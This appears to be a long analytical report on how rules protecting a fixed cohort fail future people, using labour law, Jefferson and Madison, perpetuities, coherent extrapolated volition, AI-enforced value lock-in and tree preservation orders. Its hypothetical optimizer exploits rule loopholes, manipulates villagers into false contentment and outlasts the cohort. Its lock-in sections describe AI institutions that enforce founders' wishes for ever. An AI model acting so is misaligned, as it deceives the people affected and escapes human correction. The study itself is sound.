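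An outcome can also be bad without wronging anyone. Singer imagines one universe with no sentient life and another in which several billion people have rich and happy lives. He thinks the second is obviously better, but knows of no argument likely to persuade someone who denies it. He concedes that a preference utilitarian could call the two equally good and attribute our discomfort with that conclusion to an evolved instinct to reproduce. The disagreement is about whether the absence of future happiness is a loss when nobody exists to miss it.

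Even those who count only effects on the living have reasons to worry. The last generation would grow old without younger people to produce its food or nurse it. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value, from medical research to music, would seem less worthwhile to them if they knew that nobody would come after them. An optimizer could supply food and nursing, but it would find it harder to give people a reason to continue such work. The villagers' agreement would also be weak evidence that they had lost nothing, because an optimizer persuasive enough to talk everybody out of parenthood could probably also convince them that they were content.

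### Protection through the cohort's own concern

The main reply to the four-step argument is that the living care about their successors. Parents want their children to be safe, and many people want humanity to continue, so an optimizer that harms successors or prevents them from existing also acts against the cohort. One reader of Singer's chapter went further and treated any duties concerning future people as depending on what people alive now want.

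A rule that requires the optimizer to serve the cohort's wishes can protect successors if the cohort cares about them. If the listed villagers want their children protected from the kiln, the optimizer is not allowed to build it. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on the same kind of concern to protect those outside its extrapolation base.

The reply fails for a rule that only forbids crossing the cohort's boundaries. A mother may be devastated when fumes injure her child, but her grief does not mean that her boundary was crossed. The rule protects a fetus because nobody can reach it without crossing the boundary of the mother's body. At birth the child loses that protection, and a snapshot rule gives it none of its own. The rule may still protect the child inside its parents' house, if the house counts as part of their boundary, but not outside it, such as on the road to school.

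Even a rule based on wishes protects only the successors whom the cohort cares about. In Singer's climate example, people care about their grandchildren but not much about later generations. The villagers might feel nothing for the quarry's artificial workers, or might welcome them as servants, as in future A+. Their concern may also weaken when protecting successors means giving something up, as it did in the American car industry.

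### Two-tier wages at the Detroit carmakers

In 2007 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler were in financial trouble. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the union representing their factory workers, agreed to new contracts with a lower pay scale for future employees, who had no vote. The Chicago Fed's *Recent UAW Contracts with Ford, GM, and Stellantis* (2023) says that these new hires started at roughly half the pay of existing workers, without the same pensions or retiree health care. Existing workers, the protected cohort, accepted a four-year freeze in their base wage but kept the higher scale.

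The parts maker American Axle had asked for a similar arrangement in 2004. Wendy Thompson, who led the union's local branch there, was the only member of the negotiating team to oppose it. In Michigan Public's *Behind the push to end tiers, a precarious history of solidarity* (2023), she said that once a union accepts lower pay for some workers, employers will press it to accept lower pay for everyone. The UAW's organizers had faced a similar danger in the 1930s, when employers could hire excluded Black workers to replace white strikers. Equal pay therefore protected the white members too, whether or not they cared about their Black colleagues.

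Later events partly fit Thompson's warning. The top production wage, about $28 an hour, did not rise between 2006 and 2015, while consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent. By this report's calculation, the wage lost about 15 per cent of its purchasing power. In 2009 the companies offered older workers buyouts and early retirement to make room for cheaper recruits. The 2011 contracts raised pay for workers hired since 2007 but not for those hired earlier. These events also had causes other than the tiers. The three companies' combined market share had fallen from 56 per cent in 2005 to 44 per cent in 2009, GM and Chrysler had gone bankrupt, and the terms of the government rescue prevented the union from striking until 2015.

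Michigan Public (2015) reported that about 45 per cent of workers at Fiat Chrysler, formerly Chrysler, were on the lower scale. GM and Ford could have no more than 20 to 25 per cent on it. At Fiat Chrysler, the top rate was $19.28 an hour on the lower scale and $28.50 for older workers. With everyone at the top rate for their tier, average pay would have been about $24.35, nearly 15 per cent less than if all had earned the higher rate. The company saved more each time a second-tier recruit replaced an older worker.

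The growth of the lower tier also increased its voting power. Many workers expected the tier to be capped at 25 per cent of the workforce, with those above the cap moving up to $28 an hour. Steel Market Update (2015) reported that the proposed contract contained no such cap. A union vice-president said that the 2011 contract had never contained one either, and that the cap appeared only in a summary that workers had widely circulated.

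Members rejected the proposal, with 65 per cent voting against it, the first defeat of its kind in more than 30 years, according to Fortune (2015). Since the lower tier made up only about 45 per cent of the workforce, more than a third of the older workers must have voted no, assuming equal turnout. The older workers had grievances of their own, including job security, so their votes do not prove concern for the newcomers. A revised deal promised second-tier workers $29 an hour within eight years of hiring, and members approved it with 77 per cent of the vote.

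In 2019, after a 40-day strike at GM, the union won a timetable for equal top wages. Second-tier workers already employed would reach $32 an hour in four years, and new hires in eight. But the contract still let the companies use temporary workers, thousands of whom spent years on barely $16 an hour. Chris Viola, a GM worker who counts about a dozen tiers rather than two, told Michigan Public that another picketer had defended the deal by saying people knew what they were signing up for.

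The union's leaders in 2023 had won election on the slogan "No tiers". Labor Notes' *Ford and GM Agree to End At Least One Tier* reports that during that year's strike, Ford and GM agreed to put workers at certain parts plants back on the assembly workers' wage scale. CBS News reported that the final contracts abolished two-tier wages and cut the time to reach top pay from eight years to three. Some of the lowest-paid groups received immediate raises of 53 to 88 per cent, according to Labor Notes' *Auto Workers Ratify New Contracts at the Big 3*. Retirement benefits still depended on hiring date, and workers hired since 2007 did not get the pensions or retiree health care that earlier hires had.

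The second-tier workers gained power as their numbers grew because they joined the same union as the protected cohort and could vote on its contracts. The village child may one day vote on the council, but the people who inherit a depleted world cannot vote on the decision to deplete it. Artificial workers may never get a vote, in which case even a large population of them would have no comparable way to undo the rule that excluded them.

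### When a duty depends on how many old workers remain

American labour law can give a company a reason to prefer newcomers when it takes over another employer's work. The company's duty to bargain with the existing union depends largely on whether the old firm's former employees make up a majority of its workforce. In *NLRB v. Burns International Security Services* (1972), Burns had won a contract to guard an aircraft plant, and 27 of its 42 guards there had worked for the previous contractor. The Supreme Court held that Burns had to bargain with the guards' union but did not have to honour the contract the union had signed with the previous contractor.

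In *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987), the result depended on when the Board counted the workers. A textile firm in Massachusetts had closed in 1982, and a new company reopened its plant. In January 1983 the new company had a full shift of 55 workers, 36 of them from the old firm. By April it had 107 workers, and only a minority, 52 or 53, were from the old firm. The court upheld the Board's practice of counting once a company has hired a "substantial and representative complement" of workers. The Board had placed that point in January, so the company had to bargain.

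Coverage of the new workforce had fallen from 65 per cent to 49 per cent in three months, possibly without anyone from the old firm leaving. If the Board had waited until April to count, recruitment alone would have ended the majority. Counting early limits this effect, but it also allows a union to represent a workforce most of whose members never chose it.

A new employer does not have to hire any of the old workers, although it may not reject them because they belong to a union. If it has other reasons for hiring newcomers, it can lawfully avoid the duty to bargain. Once the duty applies, it covers newcomers as well, so an employer that keeps the old workers below half of its workforce avoids bargaining over either group's pay.

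A similar threshold would seriously weaken the village rule. If the rule lapsed once the protected cohort fell below half of the population, the quarry company could end the protection of the ten listed villagers while all of them were still alive, by building eleven artificial workers.

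## Binding the future to people who are gone

Once all ten listed villagers have died, the ban on injuring them holds only because none of them is left to injure. The wishes of the same ten people could bind the village much longer. Suppose that on 1 January the council also orders all future councils to manage the common land as the existing villagers wish, and that the ten want the river meadow kept as pasture. A century later, the meadow is still pasture, although the people who now live in the village need land for houses.

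A ban on injury applies only while the people it protects are alive, but an instruction can be followed as long as there is a record of what somebody wanted. Once the clerk has written down the wishes of the ten, the duty to carry them out is as strong after the last of them dies as it was before. The share of people living under the instruction who had any say in it falls over time. This share is the same as coverage, so for a joint instruction from everyone alive in 2025 it would be only about 14 per cent by 2100.

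Lawyers call this kind of control the dead hand. Thomas Jefferson proposed one of the most radical ways to end it.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use a property and keep what it produces without owning it. The historian Herbert Sloan points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993) that writers on natural law had been saying similar things since at least the seventeenth century. But Jefferson used the premise to calculate an expiry date for laws.

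Jefferson began with a single landowner. If a man could charge his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend in one lifetime what the land would yield over several, and the land would then belong to the dead. In Jefferson's view, heirs pay a dead man's debts only because the law of their society requires it. No higher society exists to impose such a law on successive generations, so he compared them to independent nations.

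To find out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson first imagined people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he let a commitment last until a majority of the adults alive when it was made had died. He took his death rates from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which listed the ages at which 23,994 people had died. If a society had that many births a year and its members died at those ages, it would have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years.

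This term is the half-life of a closed group of adults. In a population of constant size and age structure, it equals the median age of adults minus 21, by the link between coverage and age described earlier. The median adult in Jefferson's imaginary society was therefore not quite 40, and life expectancy at birth was under 26 years. With the modern death rates used earlier for a fairly rich country, the same method gives a term of a little over 31 years.

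Jefferson counted how many of the original adults had died, rather than how many new ones had arrived. The two counts give the same date only if the population is not growing, and the United States was then growing by about 3 per cent a year. At the death rates in Buffon's table, and using the constant-rate formula for coverage, the original adults would have become a minority of living adults after only about ten years.

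Debt was Jefferson's main concern. In one example, the generation of Louis XV borrows from Genoese lenders, pays no interest for 19 years and promises 12⅝ per cent a year for ever afterwards. The lenders lose nothing, because at 5 per cent, the rate in another of his examples, an unpaid debt grows to 2.53 times its size in 19 years. Five per cent of that is 12⅝ per cent of the original loan. The borrowers spend the money on food and drink, and their successors pay all the interest. Jefferson thought that the successors owed nothing, and that lenders who knew this would stop financing wars.

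He applied the same limit to every law and constitution. Enforcing one after 19 years, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right". He anticipated the objection that people can repeal an old law they dislike. He answered that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them.

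His proposal would release the village from the old instruction about the meadow. But because it covers every law, it would also end the ban on injury while about half of the listed adults were still alive and needed it.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but did not fit the course of human affairs. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws that make irrevocable commitments such as debts, and ordinary laws, and raised different objections for each.

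Madison feared that a constitution remade every 19 years would lose the respect people give to old institutions, that regular revisions would breed factions, and that the country might have no lawful government if a new constitution was not ready in time. The last objection is the strongest, because a delay alone would leave a gap, but it applies only to a constitution that lapses before its replacement is ready. The other two are predictions, and the record since then is hard to interpret. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in 2009 that half of all national constitutions last no longer than 19 years. Frequent replacement is therefore normal, but many of those constitutions ended in the sort of upheaval Madison wanted to avoid.

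On debts, Madison argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead drained fields and built roads, and those improvements "form a charge against the living" who benefit from them. Some debts are also incurred mainly for posterity. His example was the U.S. debt, which History News Network puts at a billion dollars in 21st-century money and traces to the Revolutionary War. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such a debt.

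This objection succeeds against a fixed limit, since it is fair to ask people who enjoy the results of a loan to help repay it, but it does not justify every old debt. Madison held that the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced to them. He admitted that few national debts would pass this test, and the Genoese loan fails it completely.

Madison went on to claim that the living can repay their debt to the dead only by carrying out the wishes that the dead attached to their improvements, but this does not follow. Villagers who inherit a drained meadow may owe something for the drainage, but that debt is limited, whereas the burden of keeping the meadow as pasture grows with every family that needs a house. In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the legal scholar Ilan Wurman extends Madison's argument to the American Constitution, treating it as an improvement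 that leaves its beneficiaries in debt. The extension has the same weakness, because owing gratitude for a constitution does not determine how closely people must follow its drafters' intentions.

Ordinary laws support most property rights, so Madison expected a struggle over property every time the laws expired. Property would lose value as the expiration date approached, people would have less reason to work steadily, and the shrewd would profit at the expense of everyone else. Madison also replied to Jefferson's point about repeal that the same obstacles that prevent a legislature from repealing a bad law can prevent it from renewing a good one.

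Madison seems to be right here. Neither expiry nor continuation is the safer default for every kind of law. If the village's ban on injury lapsed unless the council renewed it, the quarry company could end the ban by obstructing one vote. If the instruction about the meadow continued until the council repealed it, anyone who profited from the pasture could keep the instruction in force the same way.

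Madison's last argument started from the premise that a majority can bind a minority only because everyone has agreed to majority rule. People who come of age later have never expressly agreed to it, so either they consent tacitly, by not objecting, or every law needs a new unanimous vote whenever somebody grows up. Jefferson did not answer this in his letter, but his scheme needs an answer because a woman who turned 21 the day after a vote would have to obey the result for almost 19 years although she had no part in it.

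But silence is evidence of consent only if people can object and have some chance of success. The obstacles to repeal that Jefferson listed may keep them from objecting or succeeding. Madison preferred to deal with that danger through wise plans of government, but this works only while the living can still change the plan.

Most commentators have shared Madison's view that the scheme was impractical, according to a Coursera course on Jefferson. Madison still said he would be glad to see the United States adopt the principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation", to stop it from placing unjust burdens on its successors.

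### Whether the dead have claims

Jefferson assumed that the dead have no rights. If he was wrong, a promise to the ten villagers might still bind the council after they die, for the villagers' own sake. But once they are dead, there seems to be nobody left for the council to wrong by breaking it.

The American philosopher George Pitcher proposed a solution in his 1984 article *The Misfortunes of the Dead*. He agreed that nothing can harm a corpse, but argued that an event after someone's death can make it true that she was harmed while she was alive. If the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, he wrote, it would be true of Reagan, even while he was in office, that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would settle which descriptions were true of Reagan without going back in time to change him. If a villager spends her life planting an orchard and the council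 fells it after her funeral, it was likewise true all along that her life's work would come to nothing.

Joel Feinberg adopted Pitcher's solution in *Harm to Others*, published the same year. He defined harm as a setback to somebody's interests. People have interests in their reputations, in causes and in their children's welfare, and they may never find out when others damage these. A woman whose friends slander her is harmed even if she dies without hearing of it. Feinberg saw no reason it should matter whether the slander began the day before her death or the day after.

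Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that the dead have no interests, because an interest requires somebody to whom things can matter. He still thought we should honour wills. The living benefit from a practice that lets each of them expect others to respect their wishes after they die, and that practice would collapse if people ignored wills whenever it suited them.

An optimizer might wait for the listed villagers to die and then open a quarry in the churchyard. If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, the quarry could still harm the villagers, so their deaths do not free the optimizer to do everything they would have hated. If Partridge is right, the quarry would harm only living people who care about the churchyard or want to rely on similar promises. On his view, an optimizer that broke a promise to the dead without anyone noticing might do no harm at all, which many people will find hard to accept.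 A rule that only forbids crossing people's boundaries lapses on either view, because the dead no longer have boundaries.

Neither view supports obeying the dead without limit. Feinberg's setbacks have to be weighed against other interests, and a dead villager's attachment to the meadow may matter less than a living family's need for a house. The dead also outnumber the living by roughly 13 to one, based on an estimate by the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organization, that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If the wishes of the dead had full weight, the living would lose almost every disagreement.

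### Lives in being

English property law is a compromise that allows the dead some control for a limited time. Under the rule against perpetuities, which grew out of the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682, a gift of property that depends on a future event fails unless it vests, or becomes definitely somebody's, within a certain period. The period ends 21 years after the death of the last of the *lives in being*, the relevant people who were alive when the gift took effect. A gift in a will takes effect when the person who made the will dies.

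Suppose a villager leaves her orchard to her first grandchild to reach the age of 21, and none has reached it when she dies. The gift is valid because her own children are lives in being, and any grandchild will turn 21 within 21 years of the death of the parent who links them to her, with an allowance for pregnancy. If she had written 25 instead of 21, the classic rule would make the gift void from the start. A grandchild might be born after her death, and every other member of the family might die the next day. That child would then need 25 years to qualify. This possibility is enough to defeat the gift, however unlikely it is.

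The rule against perpetuities uses the lifetimes of people already living to measure how long property can be tied up. Those people need not receive anything, and lawyers soon saw that they could choose people likely to live a long time. One testator, who died in 1926, tied up his estate until 20 years after the death of the last survivor among Queen Victoria's descendants then living. There were about 120 of them, some of them small children. The English courts upheld the clause in *Re Villar*, although so many people scattered across Europe would be difficult to trace.

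Jefferson's term ends when half of the adults have died, while this period lasts until 21 years after the death of the last chosen person, so it could easily exceed a century. Since a 2009 Act, England and Wales have used a flat 125 years for most new trusts instead of counting lives. Several American states let private trusts continue indefinitely. The rule has never limited the life of an ordinary statute or constitution.

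### Whose wishes an AI system would extrapolate

Coherent extrapolated volition is similar to the order about the meadow, since an AI system would carry out the wishes of one set of people. But the system would work from their idealized wishes rather than their stated ones. Arbital explains the difference with the example of the ancient Greeks. If they had programmed their values directly into an all-powerful AI, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and that choice would have bound everyone born later. Extrapolation is meant to let the Greeks discover their mistake before the AI acts.

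Yudkowsky leaves out the dead for mainly political reasons. The living can protest and withdraw their support, whereas Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and died in 1964, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Yudkowsky excludes the dead even though some of them, such as the statistician I. J. Good, did important early work on the subject, and even though he thinks their extrapolated wishes would probably be less alien than those of any other group he considers leaving out. If a large majority of the living would decide on reflection that Szilard should count, the system can include him then.

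Political power cannot be the whole reason, since the base also includes small children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death) whom doctors could revive. Yudkowsky argues that ignoring powerless people seems more callous when they are alive than when they are dead, that the relatives of anyone left out might object, and that including these groups keeps the boundary simple. People in these groups will also be present in the future that the system shapes.

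If presence in the future earns someone a place in the base, as the last of these reasons holds, then successors have the strongest claim of all. A child born the day after the extrapolation will be present in that future for longer than nearly anyone in the base, and certainly for longer than a patient who is dying that day.

Yudkowsky can reply that the people in the base would want to be fair to later generations, but this again leaves those generations dependent on the cohort's concern for them. Whether that is enough depends on how far reflection brings people's values together. Some supporters of the proposal expect that extrapolating the ancient Greeks would give nearly the same result as extrapolating people today, in which case the date of the base hardly matters. Sceptics expect people with different starting points to keep disagreeing however long they think, so for them the choice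 of base decides whose values the future will have. Nobody can currently test which view is right.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, accepts much of the proposal but finds "all currently living humans" an unsatisfying base. The proposal partly aimed to give people no motive to fight over who starts the process, but he objects that somebody could still influence the result by selectively prolonging the lives of people whose values they liked. The base also depends on accidents, such as who died last week and who will be born next week. More generally, he worries about a tyranny of the present that is radically unjust to future people, and even to people who might have existed but never will.

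In his alternative, the AI system first extrapolates the wishes of people alive at the time, but only to decide what should count as human. It then extrapolates the wishes of everyone who fits that definition, whether or not they are alive. Prolonging a few lives would then achieve little, because a few extra people would hardly change the definition. Hubinger does not think the issue matters much for aligning present AI systems, and would rather leave such questions to future people and, ideally, future AIs.

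The second stage also has problems. The set of all possible humans includes people with very strange values, who may outnumber everyone whose values resemble ours. Somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each of them, and a small change in the weights could change the result. Factions would also still have a reason to seek control of the first stage. A faction that could gain little by adding supporters to the base might still gain a great deal by controlling the definition, for instance by excluding artificial minds modelled on human ones.

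### What a timestamp would change

In reply to Hubinger, one commenter pointed out that people can already change who is alive through war and murder, and suggested fixing the base at a specified second. The commenter thought this might even be necessary, because a system that had to start again whenever somebody was born, matured or died might never reach an answer.

Whether the system needs a timestamp depends on how it works. About 132 million people are born each year and roughly 62 million die, so moving the date by a year would change the list by almost 200 million names, or more than 2 per cent of the world's population. The list would change substantially during a process that took decades, but very little during one that finished in an afternoon. A system that kept revising its instructions as the population changed would never reach a final version, but electorates also change constantly,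 and few people consider that a defect of elections.

A timestamp can mean two things, depending on whether people on the list still count if they die before the system has finished. If the base includes only those still living, the earlier definition of a protected cohort applies, and each death removes one person's say in the result. If it includes everyone who was alive at the chosen second, deaths make no difference as long as the system has a good enough record of each person. The table, which is this report's own analysis, shows when trying to influence the result would be worthwhile under each arrangement.

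| Attempt | No timestamp | Listed people who are still alive | Everyone on the list, alive or dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating supporters | until the system finishes | before the timestamp | before the timestamp |
| Killing opponents | until the system finishes | until the system finishes | before the timestamp, or later if no record of them survives |
| Prolonging supporters' lives | until the system finishes | until the system finishes | before the timestamp |
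| Changing people's minds | until the system examines them | until the system examines them | before the timestamp, if records date from then |

Only the arrangement in the last column removes most of the incentives to kill after the timestamp, and it does this by obeying people who have since died. Yudkowsky's argument that the dead cannot complain would apply to them as much as to Szilard. A drafter must either leave a motive for murder or let the wishes of some dead people count.

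All three arrangements reward manipulation before the timestamp, and when the deadline is known, the manipulation clusters around it, as two Australian policies show. In May 2004 the government announced a payment of 3,000 Australian dollars for every child born on or after 1 July. The economists Joshua Gans and Andrew Leigh estimated that parents and doctors delayed more than 1,000 births to qualify, about a quarter of them by more than two weeks. Gans and Leigh also studied the abolition of Australia's federal inheritance tax on 1 July 1979. They estimated that about 50 deaths, roughly half of those that would have been taxed in the tax's last week, moved to the week after. Some families may have misreported the date of death rather than kept anybody alive, which would have the same effect on a register.

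One more person in a base of 8.2 billion would change very little, so parents would have less reason to hurry than these families had. The danger would come from groups that could add or remove large numbers of people, especially by copying digital people just before the deadline.

Choosing a moment that has already passed would prevent this, but countries would then argue over which year to use. A country with rapid population growth would want a late date, and one with a shrinking population would want an early date. They would at least be arguing over public population totals. No date resolves Hubinger's complaint about injustice to later people, and a past date excludes even more of them.

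### Instructions that an AI system could keep for ever

Instructions from the dead have usually weakened with time, as later officials misread, ignored or replaced them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could prevent most of these failures. They think one goal an institution could preserve is always doing whatever a particular group of humans would have wanted. The extrapolation base, meaning the people whose wishes are inferred, would then be fixed at one date and used indefinitely.

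Such an institution would first have to store its instructions without errors. If each copy of a digital record has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote at that point is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five. More copies reduce the risk further, and storing them in different places protects against fires and earthquakes.

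Even a perfect text would leave gaps, because its writers could not foresee every situation. We have the words of the Bible, for example, but cannot ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that have studied the founders' views in detail. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start up an unaltered copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

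The explanation might change the copy's values. To detect this, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers, or let less-informed copies examine the reasoning of better-informed ones. If the copies could not agree, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the question in future. It could even forbid philosophy if it feared changes in values enough.

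The institution would also need loyal staff and protection from rivals. AI systems could do all the work, kept loyal by frequent resets to an earlier state and constant checks by other systems. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers supported the institution, it could watch everybody else closely enough to prevent a rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and rivals solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals indefinitely. They think a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, particularly if it accepted complete stagnation. They make no firm claim about whether anyone would build such an institution.

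William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, thinks something similar is fairly likely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares an AI-enforced constitution to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The comparison is awkward because Madison's defence of inherited laws relied on the tacit assent of living people who could object, and they could not usefully object to a constitution if its army obeyed only the ghosts.

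MacAskill also expects people to become able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, perhaps including their own children. A regime would then not need to suppress dissent, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. But the people whose instructions they followed would have produced that approval, so it would not count as tacit assent in any useful sense.

The founders would not need all this technology at the start. A government that can secure its power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more, a process MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Even a dictator now depends on people whose loyalty may waver, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that automated armies and bureaucracies would allow leaders to rule with far fewer supporters.

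MacAskill describes death as a natural brake on the persistence of values, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the replacement of dead leaders by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons. Immortality alone would therefore not preserve one generation's instructions, and the case for permanent lock-in depends more on loyal enforcement and the absence of rivals.

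Critics doubt that such an institution would go long without rivals. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his argument, asked whether natural selection among several such institutions with conflicting values might keep the future as open as the evolution of life on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years, so its rule could not last for ever. This is a fair objection to calling its rule permanent, but it would not help people born before that competition began.

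One generation's views could also persist without any founder intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies a loop in which an AI system learns what people believe and people then learn from the AI. Each side treats the other's report as new evidence, although it partly echoes that side's own earlier opinion. The paper represents trust as a matrix, W, in which each entry shows how much one participant relies on another's reported belief. If the spectral radius of W, roughly the factor by which an echo grows in each round, is greater than 1, at least one participant has no chance of settling on the truth. If W is also invertible, no participant has any chance of doing so.

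It takes surprisingly little trust to lock in a false belief. Suppose that 100 people exchange beliefs only with one AI system. Each person gives the AI's report a weight of λ₁, and the AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₂. The spectral radius is then √(100·λ₁·λ₂), which exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1. People could therefore discount what the AI tells them by almost 90 per cent and still help to lock in a false belief. The theorem describes a simplified model, and the paper acknowledges that other forces pull people away from lock-in and that nobody knows how these forces interact with the feedback loop.

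Two papers from 2026 apply the concern to values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model mathematically how a population's norms change when people use AI often. Using analysis and simulation, they find a prominent risk of lock-in when the AI's values do not adapt to those of the population. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments build the values of 2026 into systems that allocate resources. By 2050 people want different things, but the systems still follow the old values, and the institutions that might have challenged them have weakened from disuse. This is an argument about what could happen, and it depends on people giving up a great deal of control in 24 years.

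An AI system that preserves its instructions perfectly could also keep enforcing a rule after everyone the rule protects has died. Suppose the people of 2025 order such a system to protect existing people, meaning themselves, and to prevent anyone from changing the order. After about 2150 the system would have nobody left to protect, but it would still stop the people alive then from extending the protection to themselves.

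## Renewing, widening or ending the rule

If nobody can change a snapshot rule, it may go on binding people it does not protect. The village council can avoid this by reissuing the list every few years with the newcomers added, by adopting a tracking rule that protects each child from birth, or by giving the rule an expiry date. It can also impose a duty to replace, which requires somebody to supply a new protected member whenever the village loses one. The table is this report's own comparison.

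| Remedy | What it cures | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Reissuing the list | most of the fall in coverage, and most of the gain from waiting | newcomers have no protection until the next list, and opponents can exploit the deadline |
| Tracking rule | the whole fall in coverage | people can create members for the sake of what membership brings |
| Duty to replace | the fall in numbers, and the gain from each departure | members become interchangeable |
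| Expiry date | enforcement after the rule has lost its purpose | living members can lose their protection on a date known in advance |

### How much a reissued list leaves out

If the council makes a new list every T years and few people move in or out, the uncovered share of the population just before each renewal is the share younger than T. The next table applies this to the whole world, using the United Nations' 2024 estimates of the population by age in 2025. The averages assume that the age structure stays the same.

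| Interval | Uncovered just before renewal | Number of people | Average uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 0.65 billion | 4% |
| 10 years | 16% | 1.3 billion | 8% |
| 20 years | 33% | 2.7 billion | 16% |

If the rule is renewed at intervals, people born since the last renewal are unprotected, and this gap is wider in young populations. With a ten-year interval, it would reach about a third of the population in Niger but only about 7 per cent in Japan.

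Reissuing the list removes most of the reward for waiting. Under a single snapshot, the most patient optimizer in the earlier model bears only 5.5 per cent of the burden of a permanent rule. If the council renews the list every ten years and the population is steady, the optimizer bears about 92 per cent, which is the average coverage.

The right interval between lists depends on how fast the agents turn over. In the earlier example of rapidly multiplying programs, three quarters of those running would be missing from the list after one year. To keep that share to 8 per cent, the council would need a new list about every three weeks.

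Some newcomers would never be listed. Nearly five million children a year die before the age of five, most of them in their first year, so a list renewed every five years would miss the majority of them. An optimizer could cause this deliberately. The quarry company, for example, could build its artificial workers the day after one renewal and scrap them all before the next.

Shorter intervals narrow the gap but give opponents more votes to obstruct. Suppose each renewal has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Over a century, the chance that every renewal succeeds is 59 per cent with a 20-year interval, 35 per cent with ten years and 12 per cent with five. A failed renewal does more damage if the old list lapses, because everybody then loses protection. If the old list stays in force, the gap keeps growing until the council agrees on a new one.

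### Area orders and loss of identification

English law on protected trees contains some version of all four remedies. Trees are agents only in the broad sense that includes every living thing, but they die and reproduce, and a landowner who wants to build may be glad when they die. *Tree preservation orders*, section 198 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, allows a local planning authority (usually the district or borough council) to make an order preserving trees or woodlands for the sake of "amenity", roughly the public's enjoyment of them. With some exceptions, nobody may then fell, lop or wilfully damage the trees without the authority's written consent.

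A tree preservation order can specify trees individually, as a group, by area or as a woodland. An *area order* covers all the trees inside a line on a map, or all those of certain species. It suits emergencies because the authority does not have to plot each tree. But according to the government's guidance, *Tree Preservation Orders and trees in conservation areas* (2014), it protects only the trees standing when the authority made it, so a sycamore that seeds itself inside the line the following spring has no protection.

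Thirty years later, that sycamore may be as tall as its protected neighbours, and the map will not show which trees are protected. This is *loss of identification*, in which the rule is in force and some of its cohort are alive, but nobody can reliably tell them from their successors. Unlike attrition, it can make the rule useless even to the members who survive.

The uncertainty favours an owner who wants to fell trees. To win a prosecution, the authority must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the order protected the tree. Before it makes an owner replace a tree felled inside an area, it should be satisfied that the tree was there when it made the order. Felling destroys much of the evidence of a tree's age, although the rings may give an approximate age if the owner has left the stump.

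The government therefore advises authorities to use area orders only temporarily, until they can survey the trees and reclassify them, and encourages them to resurvey old orders. Wales may make reclassification compulsory. In November 2024 the Welsh Government proposed that a new area order should last only until the authority confirms it, when the order would have to specify the trees individually or as groups. *Preserving trees and woodlands* (2026), the Welsh Government's summary of the responses, records major objections from specialist tree organizations. Ministers undertook to monitor the use of area orders. The Act behind the new system became law on 27 April 2026, according to the Law Commission's *Planning (Wales) Act 2026 receives Royal Assent* (2026). The Welsh Government expects the system to start in October 2027.

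A survey can identify which trees are protected, but it does not prevent attrition, because an order that lists individual trees still covers only those that exist when it is made. Identification is easier for people, who usually have birth records. It would be harder for copied programs, which may be identical and carry whatever date their owner gives them.

### Who reissues the list, and when

The power to reissue should belong to someone who will outlast the cohort and does not gain when it dies out. The listed villagers will die, and while they live they may prefer to keep newcomers out. The quarry company would let the list shrink as they died. In England, the planning authority makes tree preservation orders and can vary or revoke them without the owner's agreement. To add trees, it must notify people with an interest in the land and consider their objections. According to the guidance,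 this makes the authority "in effect both proposer and judge". An owner cannot appeal to a minister against the order itself, but can challenge its legality in the High Court and can appeal if the authority later refuses consent for work on the trees.

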